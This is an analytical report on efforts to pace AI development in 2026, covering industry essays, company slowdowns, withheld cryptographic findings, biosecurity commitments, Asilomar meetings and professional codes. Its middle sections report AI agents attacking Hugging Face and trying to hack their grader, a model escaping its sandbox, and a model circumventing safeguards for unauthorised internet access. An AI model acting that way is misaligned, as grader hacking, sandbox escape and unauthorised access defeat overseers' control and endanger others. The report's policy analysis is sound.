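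A month later, employees of several rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which carries 1,171 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They did not ask anyone to slow down. They reasoned that society may need to buy time, that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that the world does not yet have the means to slow everyone down together.

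They did not list the tools. Presumably these would include a way for one country to check how much computing power another devotes to automated research.

This request was much weaker than the one in 2023, but it came from people developing AI. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief science officer. They could have argued for slowing their own laboratories, but Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that although going slower would help, "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines was more hopeful and wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

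In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) found no formal agreement to slow AI development as of August. However, the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them.

### Amodei's essay and the agreement of September 2026

Two events made the subject front-page news. During the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were pursuing targets nobody had asked them to attack, and they tried to hack the system that graded their work. In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

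Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that he had been persuaded by the Hugging Face attack and by a sharp acceleration in AI progress since about the summer, as AI did more of the work of building AI. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed "pacing", which he distinguished from stopping. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that they had done so.

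The plan has three steps. First, each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would help them overcome the legal obstacles. Finally, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China.

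ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of international agreement in Amodei's essay. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought it would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release for dangers in areas like cybersecurity and biology, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would, in his view, be the hardest to agree on.

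The order makes sense given what each side would have to give up. Under a ban on AI-made bioweapons, a government would give up little that it openly wants. Testing before release would mean letting others examine a valuable model. A speed limit would slow the AI progress that the countries are competing to make. Amodei answered that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage, and he compared it with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent.

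The principle of verification carries over from arms control to AI more easily than the practice does. Inspectors could count missiles, but they would have trouble seeing from outside how quickly a laboratory's models were improving one another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI advances. Verification is central to their plan because the parties do not trust each other. The plan would restrict the scale of AI training as well as dangerous research. Scale may be easier to check than the speed of improvement, since large training runs need large data centres.

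The other leaders responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Musk's post that "Dario is right" and reports that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing its development. Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow.

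Rivals who agree on so little rarely say the same thing in public, so their agreement was important in itself. But they issued no joint text. Amodei wrote in a personal capacity, Musk endorsed him in three words, and neither they nor Altman named a training run that all of them would give up.

### Objections from the White House and from critics

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He argued that "Whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, according to Duster (2026) in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*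 that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies consider the companies' fears overblown or self-serving.

Later that month, the White House signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that favours embedded evaluators, and took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline falls short of the easiest of Amodei's three levels.

The political scientist Dave Karpf also suspected self-interest, but he concluded instead that the government should do more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives push companies into a race to the bottom and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. In his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's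 sale of shares to the public. He also criticized the comparison with bank supervisors, who work inside the banks they oversee. Banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish the banks, and an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

That criticism of the evaluators is hard to answer while the scheme is voluntary. Evaluators can usefully tell the public that a company has broken a commitment, but they cannot stop a training run. Amodei partly agreed, since he asked governments to require the same access at every frontier company.

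In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US Treasury official, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company would be better off if all of them slowed down, but fears that the others will pull ahead if it slows down alone. He adds that investors make this worse. AI shares fell in the days after the essay, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI did accept some cost, since Altman said that safety concerns would delay its sale of shares.

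Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown for both countries. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without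 losing.

Lifland and Trump both see China as the main obstacle to slowing AI development in the United States. Trump sees this as a reason to go faster, while Lifland sees it as a reason to negotiate. Which of them is right depends largely on whether China would accept a deal and whether anyone could verify it, and a hotline is weak evidence on both questions.

### Which companies have slowed down

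OpenAI acted before the September agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay at OpenAI in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The two articles may describe the same decision, and in both OpenAI was reacting to an incident that had already happened.

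Anthropic at first appeared to be speeding up development despite calls to slow down. On 5 November, ABC News reported a group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. He stressed that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models.

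In the model of AI progress built by Lifland's group, the six-week delay in pre-training sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The waiting period would have a larger effect because every new model would start helping to build its successor two weeks later. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

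These numbers come from one model, and Lifland considers such estimates very uncertain. Still, it seems right that a company that stops one stage of its work but continues the rest is delayed by less than the length of the stoppage. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one his company, Anthropic, adopted. In Lifland's model, this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months.

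On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they call it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

### Models that companies held back

AI companies started to limit access to their models well before they talked about slowing down. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passably fluent text, but released only a much smaller version. The company feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Many researchers thought the danger exaggerated and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published a replica of the full model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the complete one in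 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The fear looks excessive now, as the biologists' fear of recombinant DNA did by 2004. OpenAI's caution did little harm, since the delay lasted nine months. The replica is more instructive, because it shows how soon a company's restraint stops making a difference once others can do the same work.

Seven years later the danger was easier to demonstrate. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI planned to release it broadly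 but initially limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. The following week the company delayed the launch to strengthen the safeguards.

Restricting a release is a weaker restraint than a moratorium because the company has already built the model, can use it for its own research, and gives up only some of the revenue and attention that a full release would bring. The company also does not always make the decision itself. In June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models.

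### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the competitors Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

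They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

The first public information about the encryption flaws was confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two official notices of 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA warned in a separate notice of "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay,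 2026) describes how the warnings unsettled the markets, after which the companies and the administration coordinated their statements.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic published two results that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. They were better attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher, and neither affected any system in use. The two decisions suggest the sensible rule that companies should publish such results unless doing so would expose someone to attack. But secrecy prevents independent cryptographers from checking the withheld findings or judging which systems need attention first, and the public has to trust two companies and a few officials.

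In a Fortune article on 4 December, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing cryptographic research. She favoured careful disclosure, but wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that adversaries may still find the same flaws if honest researchers slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her the next day in defence of their testing. They added that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and that finding flaws early gives defenders time to act.

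The events support her argument. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could presumably do the same. A pause before the discovery would have left everyone relying on flawed mathematics without knowing it. Her argument is weaker once a flaw is known and the repair has begun. A pause then could not guarantee that adversaries would not learn of the flaw, but it might lower the chance of a leak while banks and governments are still changing their systems. Her argument also depends on having a remedy available. Cryptographers had replacement standards ready, but nobody has a comparable remedy for a model that escapes human control, so the argument does not carry over easily to AI development as a whole.

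### Who bound themselves first

The 1974 letter stood out because its signatories were giving up experiments they wanted to do. The AI initiatives can be compared with it on that point.

| Initiative | Who acted | What they gave up themselves | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 letter | Biologists working with recombinant DNA | Two types of experiment | An evaluation of the hazards |
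| 2023 letter | Mostly people who were not training the largest models | In most cases nothing | At least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Scientists, religious leaders and public figures | Nothing | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | Nothing | No restraint to end |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The head of one company, with support from rivals | Some of Anthropic's privacy, to outside evaluators | No end date |
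| Anthropic's steps, November 2026 | One company | A training run for some weeks, and two weeks' use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | January at the earliest for the training run |
| Joint statement, December 2026 | Two rival companies | Publication of their methods | No date announced |

Anthropic and OpenAI did almost the reverse of what the biologists had done, although their December statement may look like the nearest match because rival discoverers acted together over a specific danger. Berg and his colleagues announced which experiments worried them and stopped doing them. The two companies did the research, kept the results to themselves and defended the testing that had produced them. Secrecy was probably the better choice for a mathematical flaw, since the danger lies in who knows about it. It would have protected nobody in 1974, when the danger was that an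 organism might escape.

Anthropic's steps in November are closer to the 1974 letter, because the company stopped something it wanted to do, before an accident forced it to, and asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. OpenAI's pause in August may have been the larger sacrifice, but it came after a model had escaped.

Even Anthropic's delay was shorter and much narrower than the 1974 moratorium. The biologists, including the pioneers Cohen and Boyer, halted two types of experiment for about seven months, while Anthropic halted one stage of its work for about six weeks and continued the rest. Its closest rival, writing on the same day, proposed limits for superintelligence, which does not yet exist.

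## Biologists' commitments on AI and the new meetings at Asilomar

In 1974 biologists limited their own work with recombinant DNA. Fifty years later, scientists who use AI to design proteins promised to take precautions in their own work, but did not halt any research. In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 conference, with AI as one of their themes. In April 2026 over 100 experts met there to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons.

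### The protein designers' commitments

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and protein designers use software to invent new ones for vaccines, medicines and industry. AI had recently made designers much better at this. The Institute for Protein Design's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* reports that deep learning made the institute's design work at least ten times faster and more accurate on certain problems. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) describes the fear that careless or malicious people could use such tools to make dangerous products, including bioweapons.

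The institute, part of the University of Washington, invited academics, companies, funders and the White House science office to a summit in Seattle on 25 October 2023. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the 1975 Asilomar conference was the "explicit model". Participants planned voluntary guidelines, and further discussion led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), published on 8 March 2024.

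More than 100 researchers had signed by that day. A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) counted 154 from 28 countries, and the total reached 186 by April 2025. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the signatories as leaders of research teams. Only active developers of AI for protein science may sign. Anyone else can join a separate list of supporters, who take on none of the duties. Some early reports named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as a signatory, but the statement lists him as a supporter.

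David Baker, who directs the institute and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, signed. His co-laureates, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, are not on the April 2025 list, though two of their colleagues are.

The statement contains ten commitments. Signatories promise to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, continuously look for risks in their own software, meet regularly and securely to review the dangers of their field, and report concerning research practices. The statement suggests limiting a tool's release if its developers find a serious risk they cannot resolve, but openness is the default.

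The commitments leave much to the signatory's judgment. A researcher who spent one afternoon thinking about misuse before releasing a powerful design tool could claim to have evaluated it. DeepLearning.AI's *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* called the commitments "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions".

In the third, more concrete commitment, signatories agree to buy made-to-order DNA only from suppliers that follow the industry's standard screening practices. An auditor could check most of this from a laboratory's invoices.

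### Why the making of DNA is a checkpoint

Protein design software produces a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. To make the protein, a researcher works out DNA that encodes the sequence, typically orders that DNA from a specialist company, and puts it into cells, which produce the protein. Because the design is only text until the DNA exists, the signatories regard the manufacture of synthetic DNA as "a key biosecurity checkpoint".

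In DNA synthesis screening, a company compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, a person reviews the order, and the company can refuse it. Software has no comparable checkpoint once its developers have published it, because anyone can copy it and run it in private.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a roadmap that the Institute for Progress published in June 2026, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It concludes that two decades of encouraging voluntary screening have not achieved enough.

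This limits what the protein designers could accomplish by themselves. Their purchases reward suppliers that screen, but someone planning an attack would not have signed the statement or followed its advice on choosing a supplier. The commitment can help make screening normal, but it cannot ensure that every supplier screens.

### The follow-up, and the evidence on compliance

The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the commitments. Haydon called implementation "the next and most important step" and expected to work with funders, publishers and policymakers. Publishers could have provided a means of enforcement, since the statement suggests making screening a condition of publication.

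In January 2025 scientists and policy experts met in Washington, DC, for the Responsible Biodesign Workshop, which aimed to advance that work. Samuel Curtis, who co-hosted it as a fellow of Rosetta Commons, a community of protein-modelling researchers, reports that about 40 people attended in person and about 80 others took part, presumably online. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting recommendations: screening that can cope with AI-designed sequences, better assessments of the risks and benefits of design tools, and lasting forums where scientists and policymakers can talk. These are sensible next steps, but they do not include a check on the people who had already signed.

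Nobody seems to have published figures on where the signatories buy their DNA. Slightly more evidence is available about their software. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, last updated in July 2025, records the safety steps that makers of biological AI tools have announced. For AlphaFold 3, a program from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, it lists expert consultation, tests for dangerous uses and a requirement that users identify themselves. These steps are good practice, but they are weak evidence of the statement's influence because DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories.

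The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, and Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, left data on certain viruses out of training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses, as intended. Patrick Hsu and Brian Hie, who helped to develop Evo 2, had signed the statement, as had Neil Thomas of EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3. Some signatories have therefore acted as they promised, although they might have done the same without signing.

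### Screening becomes a condition of research funding

The US government added a way to enforce the purchasing commitment. Days after the Seattle summit, and before the scientists published their text, President Biden ordered new standards for DNA synthesis screening. In April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the White House made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the new policy appeared on 5 November 2026.

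The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). The rules take full effect in October 2027. From then on, a university laboratory with a federal grant that orders DNA for a protein it has designed must use a certified supplier. The supplier must verify the customer, run any order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, and keep the record for at least eight years. If the laboratory buys elsewhere, it can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory.

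A start-up funded entirely by private investment could place the same order with an uncertified supplier without breaking the policy. The NIH's 1976 guidelines also had this weakness.

Many of those affected want Congress to go further. In June 2026 life scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the group included AI companies and members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the DNA makers' association. Companies that pay for screening have a commercial reason to want it to be mandatory, since competitors can undercut them by skipping it. Bills in both chambers would extend the rules to private buyers.

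In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that US rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers will want access to American customers. This effect may matter more than a treaty, at least at first. But screening will need constant revision as AI improves. Sentinel Bio, which funds much of this work, welcomed the November policy but acknowledged in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that screening might one day be less robust than it had hoped.

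### The Spirit of Asilomar, 2025

The anniversary summit, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", ran from 23 to 26 February 2025. Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute organised it. Luis Campos, a historian at Rice and one of the lead organisers, opened by describing three ways people remember the 1975 meeting: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elitist attempt to avoid regulation.

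In *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Cernea Clark (2025) reports that the participants included social scientists, artists, regulators, entrepreneurs and a group of 60 younger "next-generation leaders". Their five broad themes included AI, artificial cells and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. One theme covered biological weapons, which Baltimore had excluded from discussion in 1975.

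The organisers did not seek a consensus statement because the subjects and participants were so varied. Instead, participants spent about three months after the summit drafting separate texts, called entreaties, and choosing which to endorse. The organisers published any text that at least 10% of attendees, or about 30 people, had written or endorsed. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) reports that 27 qualified. One condemns biological weapons, and another proposes ways to judge the risk of releasing an organism. A third, *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025), is a video from participants working on Indigenous biotechnologies.

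Some participants were frustrated that they had not got further. Jonathan Silberg, a biologist at Rice University, called the summit "the first leg of a relay race".

### Data access levels

The entreaty on AI drew more than 100 endorsements. It proposes safety features in biological AI tools, better DNA screening, and tiered access to data. The tiers are inspired by biosafety levels, the laboratory safety grades that grew out of the 1975 process. The entreaty's supporters acknowledged that tiers would not be enough without other measures, such as checking users' credentials and monitoring for worrying behaviour.

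Rice University describes the tiers as a way to sort AI models by risk. Later work applied the idea to the models' training data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) built on the entreaty. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4.

A dataset's level depends on how much it could help an AI system learn something dangerous about pathogens. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Controls become stricter as the estimated danger rises. For especially sensitive data, the scheme recommends trusted research environments, which are secure computing systems where approved scientists run their own programs. The data never leave, and staff check the results before releasing them. The scheme applies mainly to newly created data, since recalling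 what is already public would be very hard. It would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak.

As in 1975, the safeguards match the estimated risk, but the data levels otherwise resemble biosafety levels less than their name implies. Bloomfield and colleagues warn, for example, that data at level 3 do not correspond to experiments at biosafety level 3. Data are also harder to contain than laboratory experiments, because a dataset that leaks once may remain available permanently.

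The scheme assumes that a model needs data closely related to a dangerous ability in order to acquire it, an assumption researchers have only begun to test. If future models can acquire the same abilities from harmless data, the levels will protect much less. The proposal is explicitly preliminary for this reason and includes a call for experiments that compare models trained with and without particular datasets. Nobody can restrict a dataset after it has spread, whereas biologists could loosen the 1975 rules as evidence came in.

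### The protest against self-regulation

During the summit, 49 organisations and 41 individuals published a statement rejecting it. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) quotes them calling the summit "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain". The groups, many of them critics of genetically modified crops, wanted governments to regulate biotechnology through financially independent bodies with real authority. The Canadian Biotechnology Action Network feared that the summit would be used to justify unrestricted research.

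Hurlbut, who had earlier criticized expert rule-making on human gene editing, made a related argument in *Taking responsibility* (2025). He thought the Asilomar model might win scientists the public's acquiescence in the short run but had ultimately "engendered reactive distrust".

The complaint about access is partly right. The organisers chose who came, and GMWatch reports that they turned away several scientists critical of biotechnology. But they did admit some opponents, including Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, who attended on a grant and published a hostile account, *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (Kosmehl, 2025). The range of participants was also far wider than in 1975, although this did not give the public a vote.

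CBAN's fear has not come true on AI so far. The entreaty asked for more controls, and the researchers who developed its data levels want governments to write them into law. By June 2026, many scientists and companies were also asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. The scientists and companies still disagree with the protesters about how much biotechnology to allow, but few of them are defending self-regulation on AI or DNA screening.

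### The 2026 conference on nuclear and biological security

Allison Berke, who helped devise the data levels, was also an organiser of the next Asilomar meeting. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in nearby Monterey, held it on 8 and 9 April 2026. The center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026) reports over 100 participants from AI companies, US national laboratories, foreign ministries and universities. The speakers included Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

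The organisers saw a gap between AI companies, which are usually the first to notice a new ability in their models, and the weapons experts needed to judge whether it is dangerous. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that no standing forum brings the two groups together and that existing treaties adapt too slowly. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators cut every reference to AI from the draft final document, and countries then failed to agree on it.

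The resulting text has seven principles. In outline:

1. AI must protect human survival.
2. Decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control.
3. The governance of AI must strengthen non-proliferation and strategic stability.
4. AI developers must help to anticipate and govern risks.
5. Monitoring and verification that use AI must be responsible and ethical.
6. The governance of AI must include the whole world.
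7. AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

All seven principles contain the word "must", which was rare in the 2017 principles. The explanations vary in detail. The one on nuclear weapons is fairly exact, so a government could fail to meet it. AI must not initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, people must be able to override its outputs, and states should deploy new warning and command systems only when these are shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use. Under the fourth principle, developers should assess new abilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks grow, but the text does not define a dangerous ability or specify what a developer should do on finding one.

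It is also unclear how many participants agree with the text. Five members of the conference secretariat, including Berke, adopted and signed it in June, more than two months after the meeting. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) states that the secretariat adopted it "on the basis of deliberations" among the experts. The programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists no vote. Small groups were to discuss possible principles on the first afternoon "if time permits", and the subject came up again in the closing session.

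The secretariat calls the text the first statement of a continuing "Asilomar Process" and plans a second conference for April 2027 with the UN institute and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed the need for this process, but do not name them. Supporting more meetings is easier than accepting the principles. The organisers want the next phase to reach companies and countries that do not yet see these weapons as their concern.

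### How the groups measured agreement

The three groups asked their participants for different kinds of assent, which affects how much weight each text can bear.

| Initiative | How the organisers measured agreement | Most specific result |
|---|---|---|
| Protein design commitments, 2024 | Individual signatures, 186 by April 2025 | Buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders |
| Spirit of Asilomar, 2025 | At least 10% of attendees for each of 27 texts | Proposals such as tiered access to data |
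| Asilomar principles on nuclear and biological security, 2026 | No count; the secretariat adopted the text | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |

The protein designers' signatures are the strongest evidence of agreement, because each person accepted duties by signing, but they do not show what the rest of the field thinks. Publication under the 10% rule of 2025 shows even less about the whole group's views, since 270 of 300 attendees could have disliked a text that the organisers published, and two contradictory texts could both have qualified. But the rule removed the pressure to be vague that the 90% rule had created in 2017, because a minority could make a definite proposal without softening it for everyone else.

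The 1975 organisers also wrote the final wording themselves, but only after the participants had voted on a draft. The 2026 secretariat could likewise put the seven principles to a vote at its second conference and publish the count. The companies and states that now support the process anonymously would then have to decide whether they also support its rules.

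## Codes and declarations by professional communities

The meetings at Asilomar lasted a few days, and afterwards the participants had no authority over one another. A professional society lasts much longer, so it can revise its code of ethics as technology changes. It can also admit and expel members, write technical standards, and run the journals and conferences where its members want to publish. *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, a University of Calgary course page by Kremer, explains that professional associations have long used codes to regulate their members and so convince the public that the profession deserves to regulate itself.

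### The ACM code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) last revised its code in 2018, when it had nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. The previous version dated from 1992. ACM (2018) defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust", and obliges members who cause harm by accident to undo or reduce it as far as they can. Members must also report any sign that a system might do harm. If their leaders do nothing, members may have to blow the whistle, but only after assessing the situation carefully, because mistaken reports can also do harm.

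The ACM code singles out machine learning, saying members should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce its risks. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently while the system is in use, or not deploy it. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 reasoned similarly about organisms they could not yet assess. But ACM does not specify how often developers should reassess risks or how much risk is acceptable, so a company that retested its chatbot twice a year could claim to comply.

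Anyone may complain about an ACM member, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. In the version of its enforcement procedures archived in 2022, ACM gives the chair of its ethics committee sole discretion over whether to pursue a complaint. After an inquiry, the chair can recommend anything from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing in ACM's journals or expulsion. A member who disagrees can have a hearing before ACM's council, where a sanction needs the votes of three-quarters of all council members. The proceedings are largely confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often ACM punishes members.

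Suppose an ACM member at an AI company knows that a new model has failed a safety test and keeps quiet while the company releases it. A colleague could file a complaint, but ACM might decline to hear it, since its procedures allow that when another organisation has a greater interest in the matter or a court is already considering it. If ACM did expel the member, she would still have her job. The procedure covers only individual members, so it would not apply to the company.

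### Whether reading the code changes decisions

A code could still do good without punishing anyone, if people who read it made better decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined being a newly hired lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

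Participants then considered 11 dilemmas, most of them based on questions that developers had posted online or on an earlier study of business ethics. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during inspections. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics said they would build the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

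The null result is limited evidence that the code has no effect. With about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code's text adds to a general appeal to behave well. Participants reported what they would do rather than what they had done. Some earlier experiments in other fields found that codes reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect.

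Knowledge of a real case may work better than a list of principles. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would have built the software. Of the other 44 students, 12 would have. However, the researchers did not control which students knew the story, so those who knew it may have differed in other ways.

Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that keeping an up-to-date code was admirable, but the profession now had to find out what does promote ethical behaviour. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with people who build AI models.

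### From codes to technical standards

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also has a code, which commits members to put public safety, health and welfare first and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger people or the environment. The IEEE can censure, suspend or expel members who break the code, but expelled engineers, like expelled ACM members, can generally keep working.

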